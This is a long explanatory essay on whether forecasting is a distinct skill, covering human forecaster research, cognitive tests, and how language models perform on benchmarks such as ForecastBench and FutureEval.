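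Intelligence and effort are harder to separate than the three groups of predictors suggest. People with higher intelligence and knowledge scores updated more often, and this accounted for part of their advantage. Controlling for effort therefore also removes some of the effect of intelligence. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues propose defining foresight as predicting the future accurately, with accuracy counting for more as time passes. This makes updating part of the ability itself, so a person who forecasts well once and never returns to the question has less foresight than one who keeps the forecast up to date.

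Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. Scores on the pattern puzzles correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. The researchers had predicted that the correlation would fall if practice could make up for lower intelligence. The decline also fits the idea that forecasting depends partly on methods that people learn. But the later questions were different and might have depended less on the kind of reasoning that pattern puzzles test.

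### How intelligence tests compare with other signs of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures for finding good forecasters. They sorted the measures into five families and listed them roughly in order of how closely each is related to skill:

1. **Accuracy measures** use the outcomes of resolved questions. Some score the forecasts themselves. Others measure how much worse the crowd's combined forecast would be without a particular person.
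2. **Intersubjective measures** compare a person's forecasts with other people's. If the crowd says 80% and someone says 70%, the squared difference on the doubled scale is 0.02. People who stay close to the crowd tend to be accurate because the crowd usually is.
3. **Behavioural measures** include how often people update, how extreme their first forecasts are and how they explain their reasoning.
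4. **Dispositional measures** are tests of intelligence, thinking style and personality.
5. **Expertise measures** include knowledge quizzes, degrees, publications and media appearances.

Intelligence tests therefore predict accuracy less well than records of what forecasters do. This ranking fits the tournament data, but it isn't evidence of a separate forecasting skill. Past accuracy reflects everything that made a person accurate, including intelligence and effort, so it would be the best predictor even if forecasting were only intelligence applied with care. Dispositional tests are still useful because an organisation can give them to people who have never made a forecast.

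The ranking also depends on which intelligence tests researchers use. Most studies have used short tests designed for other purposes. A longer set of tests, chosen with forecasting in mind, might do much better.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have built a one-hour test that combines cognitive tasks with short forecasting questions, described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The test is meant to identify good forecasters without a tournament that lasts for months.

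*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* describes how the institute tried out the tasks on two samples. For a pilot study, the institute recruited 170 people on Facebook. After a screening survey, they completed three weekly surveys, two with cognitive tasks and one with 15 forecasting questions. About eight months later, 1,194 people did the same tasks and answered 36 forecasting questions.

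The table shows what people do in each task and how strongly their scores correlated in the pilot with their scores on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. For tasks with two versions, it gives both correlations.

| Task | What people do | Correlation with Raven's matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | Complete a visual pattern | – |
| Shipley abstraction | Complete an abstract sequence | 0.71 |
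| Denominator neglect | Quickly choose the lottery with the better odds | 0.58 and 0.58 |
| Number series | Continue a sequence of numbers | 0.57 |
| Cognitive reflection | Solve problems with tempting wrong answers | 0.55 |
| Decision rules | Apply a stated rule to choose between televisions | 0.54 |
| Bayesian updating | Revise a judgment as balls come out of a box | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| Graph literacy | Read charts | 0.48 |
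| Shipley vocabulary | Recognise what words mean | 0.47 |
| Coherence forecasting | Give related statements probabilities that fit together | 0.47 |
| Risk perception | Estimate the chances of various events | 0.44 |
| Leapfrog | Notice when the worse of two options has become the better one | 0.41 |
| Impossible questions | Answer quiz questions, some of which have no right answer | 0.31 |
| Resistance to framing | Give the same answer when the wording of a choice changes | 0.29 |
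| Time series | Extend a noisy trend on a chart | 0.19 |
| Berlin Numeracy | Solve problems about probability | 0.12 |

Denominator neglect is the tendency to judge a proportion by its numerator. In the test for it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery*, a software package for running the tasks, people have five seconds to choose between a small lottery and a large one. By default, the small lottery has 10 coins and the large one has 400. If the small lottery has one gold coin and the large one has 28, the small one is the better choice, because it offers a 10% chance of gold against 7%. People who look only at the number of gold coins will choose the large one. In other rounds the lottery with more gold coins is also the better choice, so always picking the small one doesn't work.

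The Bayesian updating task is closer to real forecasting. Suppose one box contains 70 blue balls and 30 red ones, and another contains 30 blue and 70 red. A helper picks a box at random, then repeatedly draws a ball from it, shows its colour and puts it back. In the easy version, people judge which box the balls come from. In the hard version, they estimate the probability that the next ball will be blue.

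The odds in favour of the mostly blue box start at 1 to 1. A blue ball is 7/3 times as likely to come from that box as from the mostly red one, so each blue ball multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each red ball divides them by 7/3.

| Ball drawn | Odds of the mostly blue box | Probability of the mostly blue box | Probability that the next ball is blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 58% |
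| Blue | 5.4 to 1 | 84% | 64% |
| Red | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 58% |
| Blue | 5.4 to 1 | 84% | 64% |
| Blue | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | 67% |

The last column never rises above 70%, because even the mostly blue box contains red balls. If the boxes were split 60 to 40, the same five draws would make the mostly blue box only 77% likely. A good forecaster similarly has to change a forecast a lot after strong evidence and only a little after weak evidence.

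For the forecasting questions, people estimate numbers instead of the probability of an event, such as how much US food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. They give five estimates in increasing order, which together describe how likely they think different values are (Setti et al.). The highest might be a value that they think the result has a 95% chance of staying below.

For a 95% estimate, the scoring rule multiplies the size of the miss by 0.05 if the result is lower than the estimate and by 0.95 if it is higher. If someone gives 4% as their 95% estimate for food inflation, a result of 3% adds 0.05 to their score and a result of 5% adds 0.95. Lower scores are better, so people do best by stating the range they really expect.

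### What "75% of the variance" means

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test accounts for 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. This is a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.22 for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. But the test includes forecasting questions, so part of the 75% comes from using people's accuracy on some forecasting questions to predict their accuracy on others. The figure therefore doesn't show that cognitive ability accounts for three-quarters of forecasting skill.

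Scores on the cognitive tasks alone predict forecasting accuracy well, but they account for slightly less than half of its variance. People's average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.70 in the pilot (49% of the variance), and a statistical summary of the scores correlated with it at about 0.67 in the larger study (45%).

The abstract doesn't say whether the 75% refers to measured accuracy or to accuracy corrected for noise. A test can't account for luck, so the share of measured variance it explains can't exceed its own reliability multiplied by the reliability of the accuracy scores. To reach 75% without a correction, that product would have to be at least 0.75 (about 0.87 for each reliability if they were equal), even if the test measured exactly the ability that makes people accurate. That would be impressive for a one-hour test. With a correction, a test with a reliability of 0.9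 would need to explain only 47% of the measured variance if the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.7 (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7). The uncorrected figure is the one that matters to an employer using the test to predict how well people will do on a few dozen questions.

The study also covered a short period. Participants answered forecasting questions in waves, and Setti and colleagues used the second, fourth and sixth waves to predict accuracy in the first and seventh, which were about a month apart. Predicting the first wave from later ones is a fair way to test whether different questions measure the same ability, but it doesn't show whether people with high scores will still forecast well two years later.

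Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile. If the test had nothing to do with forecasting ability, only a quarter would have. But the test would be a crude way to find superforecasters. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 applicants are as good as superforecasters, and an organisation keeps everyone above the 75th percentile. It will keep 250 people, including about 13 of the 20, and reject the other seven. The test would still save time, because the organisation would have fewer people's forecasts to track.

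The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters. This supports the sceptics who think that superforecasters are not especially rare among able people. But the test's questions may be poor at separating very good forecasters from good ones. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* found this weakness in the cognitive tasks, most of which give more information about people of below-average ability than about people above it.

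### Why the new tests predict accuracy so much better

The people in the new studies probably varied more in intelligence, because the Good Judgment Project admitted only graduates while the pilot recruited people on Facebook. This could explain part of the rise in the correlation from 0.22 to 0.67. To explain all of it, intelligence would have to vary about four times as much in the new sample, which isn't plausible.

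Longer testing must also have helped, since the full set of tasks in the pilot took about 103 minutes and averaging 20 scores removes much of the noise in each. But a set that took 17 minutes still correlated with accuracy at 0.61, so test length can't be the whole explanation either.

The kind of forecast probably matters too. Giving five increasing estimates of next month's inflation requires extending a trend and judging how much it varies. These are numerical tasks, so it isn't surprising that numerical tests predict who does them well. The pilot's questions covered politics and entertainment as well as economics, but every one was about a quantity with a past record that people could extend. None was like the tournament's questions about whether a particular leader would stay in power.

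Carelessness could also have raised the correlation. A person who clicks through a survey without thinking will do badly on number series, lotteries and forecasts. A few such people can create a strong correlation, especially when the scoring rule heavily penalizes wild estimates. If carelessness explains much of the correlation, the correlation should be much weaker among people who score above average on the tasks.

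### Bias, information and noise

A test can predict accuracy without showing what accurate forecasters do differently. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers proposed a statistical model that attributes inaccurate forecasts to bias, too little information, and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high, or too low, across many questions. Information is the variation in a person's forecasts that correlates with what happens, and noise is the rest of the variation.

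As a simplified example of how these affect the Brier score, suppose half of a set of events have a 70% chance of happening and the other half have a 30% chance.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 70% and 30% | 0.21 |
| Biased | 80% and 40% | 0.22 |
| Noisy | 10 points too high or too low, at random | 0.22 |
| Less informed | 60% and 40%, each correct on average | 0.24 |
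| Uninformed | 50% for everything | 0.25 |

The biased and noisy forecasters get the same score, but for different reasons. Subtracting ten percentage points from every forecast would correct the biased forecaster, but no fixed adjustment would help the noisy one. Averaging the forecasts of many people would reduce the noise as long as their errors were unrelated, but it would not remove a bias they shared.

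In the model, each event happens if a hidden quantity is above a threshold, and forecasters receive imperfect signals of that quantity. By comparing many forecasts with the outcomes, the model estimates how much of the variation in forecasts follows the hidden quantity and how much is noise.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project. Training, teamwork and selecting the top forecasters all improved forecasts partly by reducing noise. Superforecasters owed their advantage more to lower noise than to a better reading of the news.

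Judging similar evidence in similar ways may therefore be another shared habit that could produce a general factor without any special talent. The superforecasters' low noise could also come from working in teams, since discussing a question with 11 colleagues tends to correct erratic forecasts.

Setti and colleagues also define ability as something close to low noise in their model of the short forecasting questions. They assume that everyone tends to miss in the same direction on a given question, and that ability only reduces how widely a person's errors spread around that typical miss. On a question where ability has a moderate effect (0.5 in their model), the errors of a person one standard deviation above average spread only 61% as widely as an average person's. As a result, people get the highest ability score by matching the forecast the model predicts for each question, even where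 that forecast is wrong. A person who correctly foresaw a sudden jump in prices could get a lower score for it. High scores therefore identify dependable forecasters, who may not be the right people to consult about surprises.

### A separate skill or numerical reasoning

The main evidence for a separate skill comes from *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which finds that Bayesian reasoning, like sensitivity to base rates, helps predict forecasting performance even after accounting for intelligence test scores. This is the right kind of evidence, but a second intelligence test can also seem to add something new, so the result needs support from how the tasks relate to one another.

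Some of those relationships favour the sceptics. Scores on the two versions of the denominator neglect task correlated with Raven's matrices at 0.58, and scores on number series, an ordinary reasoning test, correlated with Raven's matrices at 0.57. By this measure, denominator neglect looks as much like an intelligence test as number series does. A single score summarising all 20 cognitive measures also predicted forecasting about as well as anything the researchers tried.

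Allowing for noise makes the specialised tasks look more distinct. The correlation between two versions of a task gives a rough estimate of its reliability, which is 0.82 for denominator neglect and 0.75 for Bayesian updating. If the matrices and the Shipley abstraction test each have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlations with the matrices are:

- 0.89 for Shipley abstraction;
- 0.72 for denominator neglect;
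- 0.60 for Bayesian updating.

Abstraction and the matrices seem to measure nearly the same thing. Bayesian updating overlaps with intelligence, but a good deal of what it measures is distinct from it. These figures depend on the assumed reliability of 0.8, and a task can differ from an intelligence test in ways unrelated to forecasting.

Numerical reasoning is harder to rule out because the numeracy tests were poor. The one in the Good Judgment Project was too easy. The Berlin Numeracy test, used in the pilot, has only a few problems and correlated weakly with almost everything, so its scores may have been mostly noise. Its low correlations with the first version of denominator neglect (0.25) and the two versions of Bayesian updating (0.17 and 0.22) are therefore weak evidence that those tasks measure something other than numeracy. Number series correlated more strongly, at 0.59 with the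 first version of denominator neglect and at 0.41 and 0.31 with Bayesian updating. On this evidence, denominator neglect could be largely numerical reasoning, while Bayesian updating is the better candidate for a separate skill.

The strongest evidence that accuracy depends on more than intelligence comes from the Good Judgment Project's training in probability. Because the training was randomly assigned, the people who received it were no more intelligent, on average, than those who didn't (in the 2015 data, training correlated with scores on the pattern puzzles at only 0.02), yet they forecast more accurately. Less than an hour of instruction is unlikely to have raised their intelligence, so it must have taught them something else useful for forecasting. If part of the difference between good and bad forecasters comes from methods like those taught in the training, then forecasting is a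 skill that some people have already picked up and others can learn.

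## How well language models forecast and what the benchmarks measure

Developers now give language models some of the advice that helps people forecast better. Metaculus has run dozens of models with nearly the same prompt since 2024. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left until the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

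### From a question to a probability

A model's training text usually ends months before a forecasting question opens, so most harnesses start with a search. In Metaculus's basic setup, a program gets a summary of recent news from a service called AskNews and pastes it into the prompt, along with the question's background, the rule for deciding the answer, and the date. More elaborate harnesses let the model read what it has found and choose what to look up next. In a live test, removing search made one system, AIA Forecaster, much less accurate, with a Brier score 3.6 times as high, according to Metaculus's (2026) synthesis of research on AI forecasting.

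The model then writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and answered 7%. It reasoned that this would require several unlikely steps: defeating more than 200 viruses, getting a product through trials and approval, and persuading people to use it against a mild illness. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

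Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A harness can run the model several times and combine the results. Suppose five runs give 55%, 60%, 62%, 65% and 95%, and the model misread the question in the last run. The average is 67%, but the median is 62%, which the misreading hardly affects. Many harnesses also combine forecasts from different models, whose errors are less likely to coincide. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, has another model read all the others' reasoning and produce the final forecast.

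The last step is *recalibration*, which corrects a habit of being too cautious or too confident. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The developer picks *a* and *b* to fit the model's record on resolved questions. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and a forecast of 90% becomes 96%. Metaculus found that this improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. The gain is small, but it can change the result of a close comparison. In a test by Phan and colleagues on 177 past questions, a model scored worse than a human crowd before recalibration (0.0999 against 0.0952) and better afterwards (0.0934), although the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated.

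### What the harness adds

Metaculus estimates that a good harness improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its Fall 2025 tournament, the top five bots with harnesses beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question, and new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. That implies a gain equal to 6 to 12 months of progress. These figures probably overstate the benefit of a harness, because Metaculus picked the top five after seeing the results, and some of their lead must have been luck.

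The model still matters more than the harness when the model is weak. No prompt that Metaculus tried raised an older model to the level of the best ones, and in the first four tournaments simple bots with the newest models often finished in the top five. Simple bots have since ranked lower as more developers have adopted the newest models. One of Metaculus's own basic bots won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in Spring 2026.

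In a survey of 39 bot makers, the winners' harnesses made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and drew on more sources of research. The hours people spent building their bots hardly correlated with their scores (0.08). Prompts that told models to use Bayesian reasoning did worse than average in two experiments, even though people who are good at Bayesian reasoning tend to forecast well.

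A bot's rank also depends on whether its program works. One developer lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. In Spring 2026, FutureSearch's bot had an average score good enough for the top five but finished 41st, because the ranking uses total points and the bot had answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from templates and public data. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are *market questions*, from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether a human would set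 foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

Systems join at different times and answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. For a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Lower adjusted scores are better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scored 0.01, which adjusts to −0.03, while one who said 60% scored 0.16, which adjusts to +0.12. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy.

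There are two main leaderboards. On the *baseline* leaderboard, models work without tools and don't see market prices. The *tournament* leaderboard allows any harness and includes a recent market price in the prompt. The comparisons with superforecasters come from the tournament leaderboard.

Since March 2026 the Institute has published its results on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

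Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Higher scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70. For a single forecast, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute error, and scoring by absolute error rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The Institute takes the square root only after averaging over many questions, which makes that incentive negligible.

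Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model in the Forecasting Research Institute's sample, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A straight-line projection suggested that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. By March 2026, the projected date had slipped to May 2027. In July, the Institute reported that several systems had probably reached parity.

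Cassi's system did best. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These tests found no statistically significant difference, but they don't show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because many concern novel, one-off events.

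Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters there earlier, in March, but that three had fallen behind by mid-April as more questions resolved.

### FutureEval

For its benchmark, described in *FutureEval* (2026), Metaculus ranks models that all use the same prompt, runs tournaments for other people's bots, and has human forecasters answer some of the same questions. People write the questions, and the answers can be yes or no, a number, or one of several options. One question from Spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

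Ten Metaculus Pros forecast on a subset of each season's questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. In Spring 2026 the subset had 99 questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots on the bot team by their performance on the season's other questions, so they couldn't qualify through luck on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

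The head-to-head score on such a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pro team gave it. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bot team would typically have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability where Pros gave 50% |
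|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | 49.9% |

The Summer 2026 results, which Wilson published on December 1, are the closest yet. The p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. The p-value also implies the wide interval in the table, so either team could be about six points better. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be chance, but the improvement from Spring to Summer 2026 could be chance (p = 0.784).

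Individual Pros have done better against individual bots than the Pro team has against the bot team. In Spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, but the two teams nearly tied, possibly because averaging helps most when forecasters disagree, and the bots may have disagreed more than the Pros. The Pro team also did better on 64% of the questions, but the bot team's wins tended to be by larger margins. By the summer, only four Pros finished above every bot.

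Humans and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about 50 questions. Two people finished ahead of Preseen's bot in Spring 2026. On August 20, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. How impressive a rank is also depends on the opponents. One of Metaculus's basic bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the Spring Cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

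### A human score from 2024

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not been scored on new questions since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute is comparing constantly improving models with old forecasts from people who hardly updated them. The Institute accepts part of the criticism. It warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It also says the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead.

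The old baseline could favour either side. It may favour the models, because people can now use AI themselves and developers have had two years to study the templates for dataset questions. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But the superforecasters' score comes from the median of a group, which is usually better than most of its members. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 article objected that it would be fairer to compare one model with one person. That objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

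The human sample is also small. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved, while the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi's is −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The two scores differ by much less than the uncertainty in either.

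The two sets of questions could also differ in a way that the adjustment misses. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the market is uncertain, so a set with many such questions would make whoever answered it look better than they are. But correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

Scores from different dates can't be compared on the Brier Index. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the Institute adds the market's average Brier score to each adjusted score before taking the square root, and that average had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077.

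The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. FutureEval's Pros answer the same questions as the bots every season, so FutureEval is the better evidence of how AI now compares with top forecasters, though only on questions that resolve within months.

### The price in the prompt

On the tournament leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and some models repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

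Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the market price. In August 2026 the market's average Brier score on the due date was 0.0769. A copy of that day's price has an adjusted score of zero, so its index is (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score 0.0076 higher, so copying it would give an index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.9.

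| Forecast | Adjusted score | Adjusted score plus 0.0769 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored significantly below the market. None scored significantly above it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market in separate tests. Those tests are reasonable to consider because other people had singled out both the system and the superforecasters beforehand.

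Dominus overstates the result by describing the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown. The test used adjusted scores, which compare forecasts with the price on the due date, and no prompt included that price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than they would have by copying the older price in the prompt, which is still a poor result.

In the Institute's own baseline runs, the typical index without the market price was 51.5, barely better than saying 50% every time. With the price, it was 68.1, still below the 70.9 for copying the price. These models had no access to news, so the test doesn't show how a system with a good search tool would do without the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reports that larger models have not improved at adding information beyond the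 price, and that superforecasters added far more than the models did, though its human data come from a single round.

The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a model copied it, since a good forecaster will usually agree with a good market. But among entries that mostly follow the price, differences in score may largely reflect how closely they follow it, which is a poor measure of forecasting ability.

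The Financial Times tested AI against the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight decisions a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 can include little more than a dozen.

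Some AI companies claim to beat markets by a wide margin. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This could be true even if the same AI would score below the market on ForecastBench, because a trader can search hundreds of markets and bet only on the few that seem mispriced, while a benchmark counts every question.

### The argument about a ceiling

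If AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, it may soon overtake them or stop near their level. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical that superhuman AI is near, predict that it will stop. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they argue that AI can far surpass people only at the relatively few tasks where human limitations matter most, such as chess. They think that most of the remaining error in geopolitical forecasting is irreducible, because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They expect AI not to "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially those working in teams.

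A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote supports this view. On sports results and box-office takings, prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than forecasting 50% every time. Metaculus Pros beat that baseline by 0.13, mostly on geopolitics, so they had already removed three times as much uncertainty as one would think possible from the sports data.

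Alexander is about 70% confident that AI will forecast much better than the best humans, and estimates how much better on a scale where Pros score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves by as much as it has in chess, it will reach about 85. When a good market puts an event at 50% and the event happens, the 56-point AI would have given it 54% on average, and the 85-point AI 62%. Alexander admits that these are rough calculations from loose analogies, but they show that AI could be clearly superhuman and still often be wrong.

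The amount of irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster can find out. For events with a 50% chance, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.25. If satellite images show which half of these events have an 80% chance and which half have a 20% chance, the best possible score falls to 0.16. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people make nearly the best use of the information they have, AI could still overtake them by finding more. But extra research won't help much with an election if there is little useful information left to find.

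FutureEval's results don't yet favour either side. The bots caught up quickly and have been roughly level for two seasons, which could mean either that they have reached a ceiling or that they are on their way to overtaking. If their head-to-head score rose by 0.9 points a month, the rate at which the underlying models have been improving, they would be about 11 points ahead after a year. One season would probably be enough to detect a lead that large.

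### Telling very good forecasters apart

A ceiling would also make it harder to tell which forecaster is better. In Aldous's model, a typical error of σ adds σ² to a forecaster's expected Brier score. The table compares pairs of forecasters in which one is always twice as accurate as the other. It shows the true gap between their expected scores and how many questions it could take for that gap to reach two standard deviations if their errors are unrelated.

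| Typical errors (σ) | True gap in Brier score | Questions needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.0300 | About 220 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.0075 | About 890 |
| 0.05 and 0.025 | 0.0019 | About 3,600 |

When two forecasters both halve their errors, the gap between their scores shrinks to a quarter. Their forecasts also become more alike, which reduces the effect of luck, but only by half. Telling them apart therefore takes four times as many questions. Pros and bots share roughly 100 questions each season, which is far too few to separate very good forecasters whose errors differ by only a few percentage points.

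Easy questions can expose a careless forecaster, but they hardly distinguish a good one from an excellent one. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 2% chance, someone who says 4% should expect a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than someone who says 2%.

The same effect lowers the reliability of a whole set of scores. If scores have a reliability of 0.85 and every forecaster's errors then halve, the reliability falls to about 0.59, and two equally long tests of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.59. A weak correlation between the best AI systems' scores on different kinds of questions could therefore mean that the systems have separate skills, or just that they are all close to the limit.

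## Whether language models' forecasting scores reflect one ability

Language models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on most others. If forecasting scores follow the same pattern, users could choose an AI forecaster by its general test results and would learn little more from its forecasting record. If they don't, forecasting requires some ability that developers have to train and test separately.

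### The general capability factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) measured how language models' scores on different tests correlate, as Spearman had done with schoolboys' scores. They compared 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. This factor is the *general capability factor*, which appears when researchers compare many models on many benchmarks.

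The tests correlate strongly partly because of how they were designed. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. The six shortest tests had an average correlation of only 0.63 with each other. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. All 12 tests used text, so they covered a narrower range of abilities than a good human intelligence test, which also includes spatial puzzles.

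Analyses of newer models have found a factor at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the *common* variance.

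The two percentages measure different things. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounts for 74.5% of what the three capture together. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, its share would have been 100% by definition. The two studies also aren't independent, because both took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### Why a factor across models differs from one across people

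Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed all correlate, because older children do better at all three. Size and release date have a similar effect among language models. Developers train models on much of the same text, copy one another's methods, and try to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a newer and larger model tends to be better at almost everything.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, models' scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of *parameters*, the values a model learns in training. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 reasoning tasks whose scores correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average fell to 0.48.

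Kearns argues that the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance, is largely a proxy for the language models' size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model and also put the scores on a different scale, three main factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But changing the scale without including size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because of the new scale, not because size was included. The number of abilities that a set of scores seems to reflect can therefore depend on the scale used.

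Developers of the best models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing its effect from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, though, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than twice as large.

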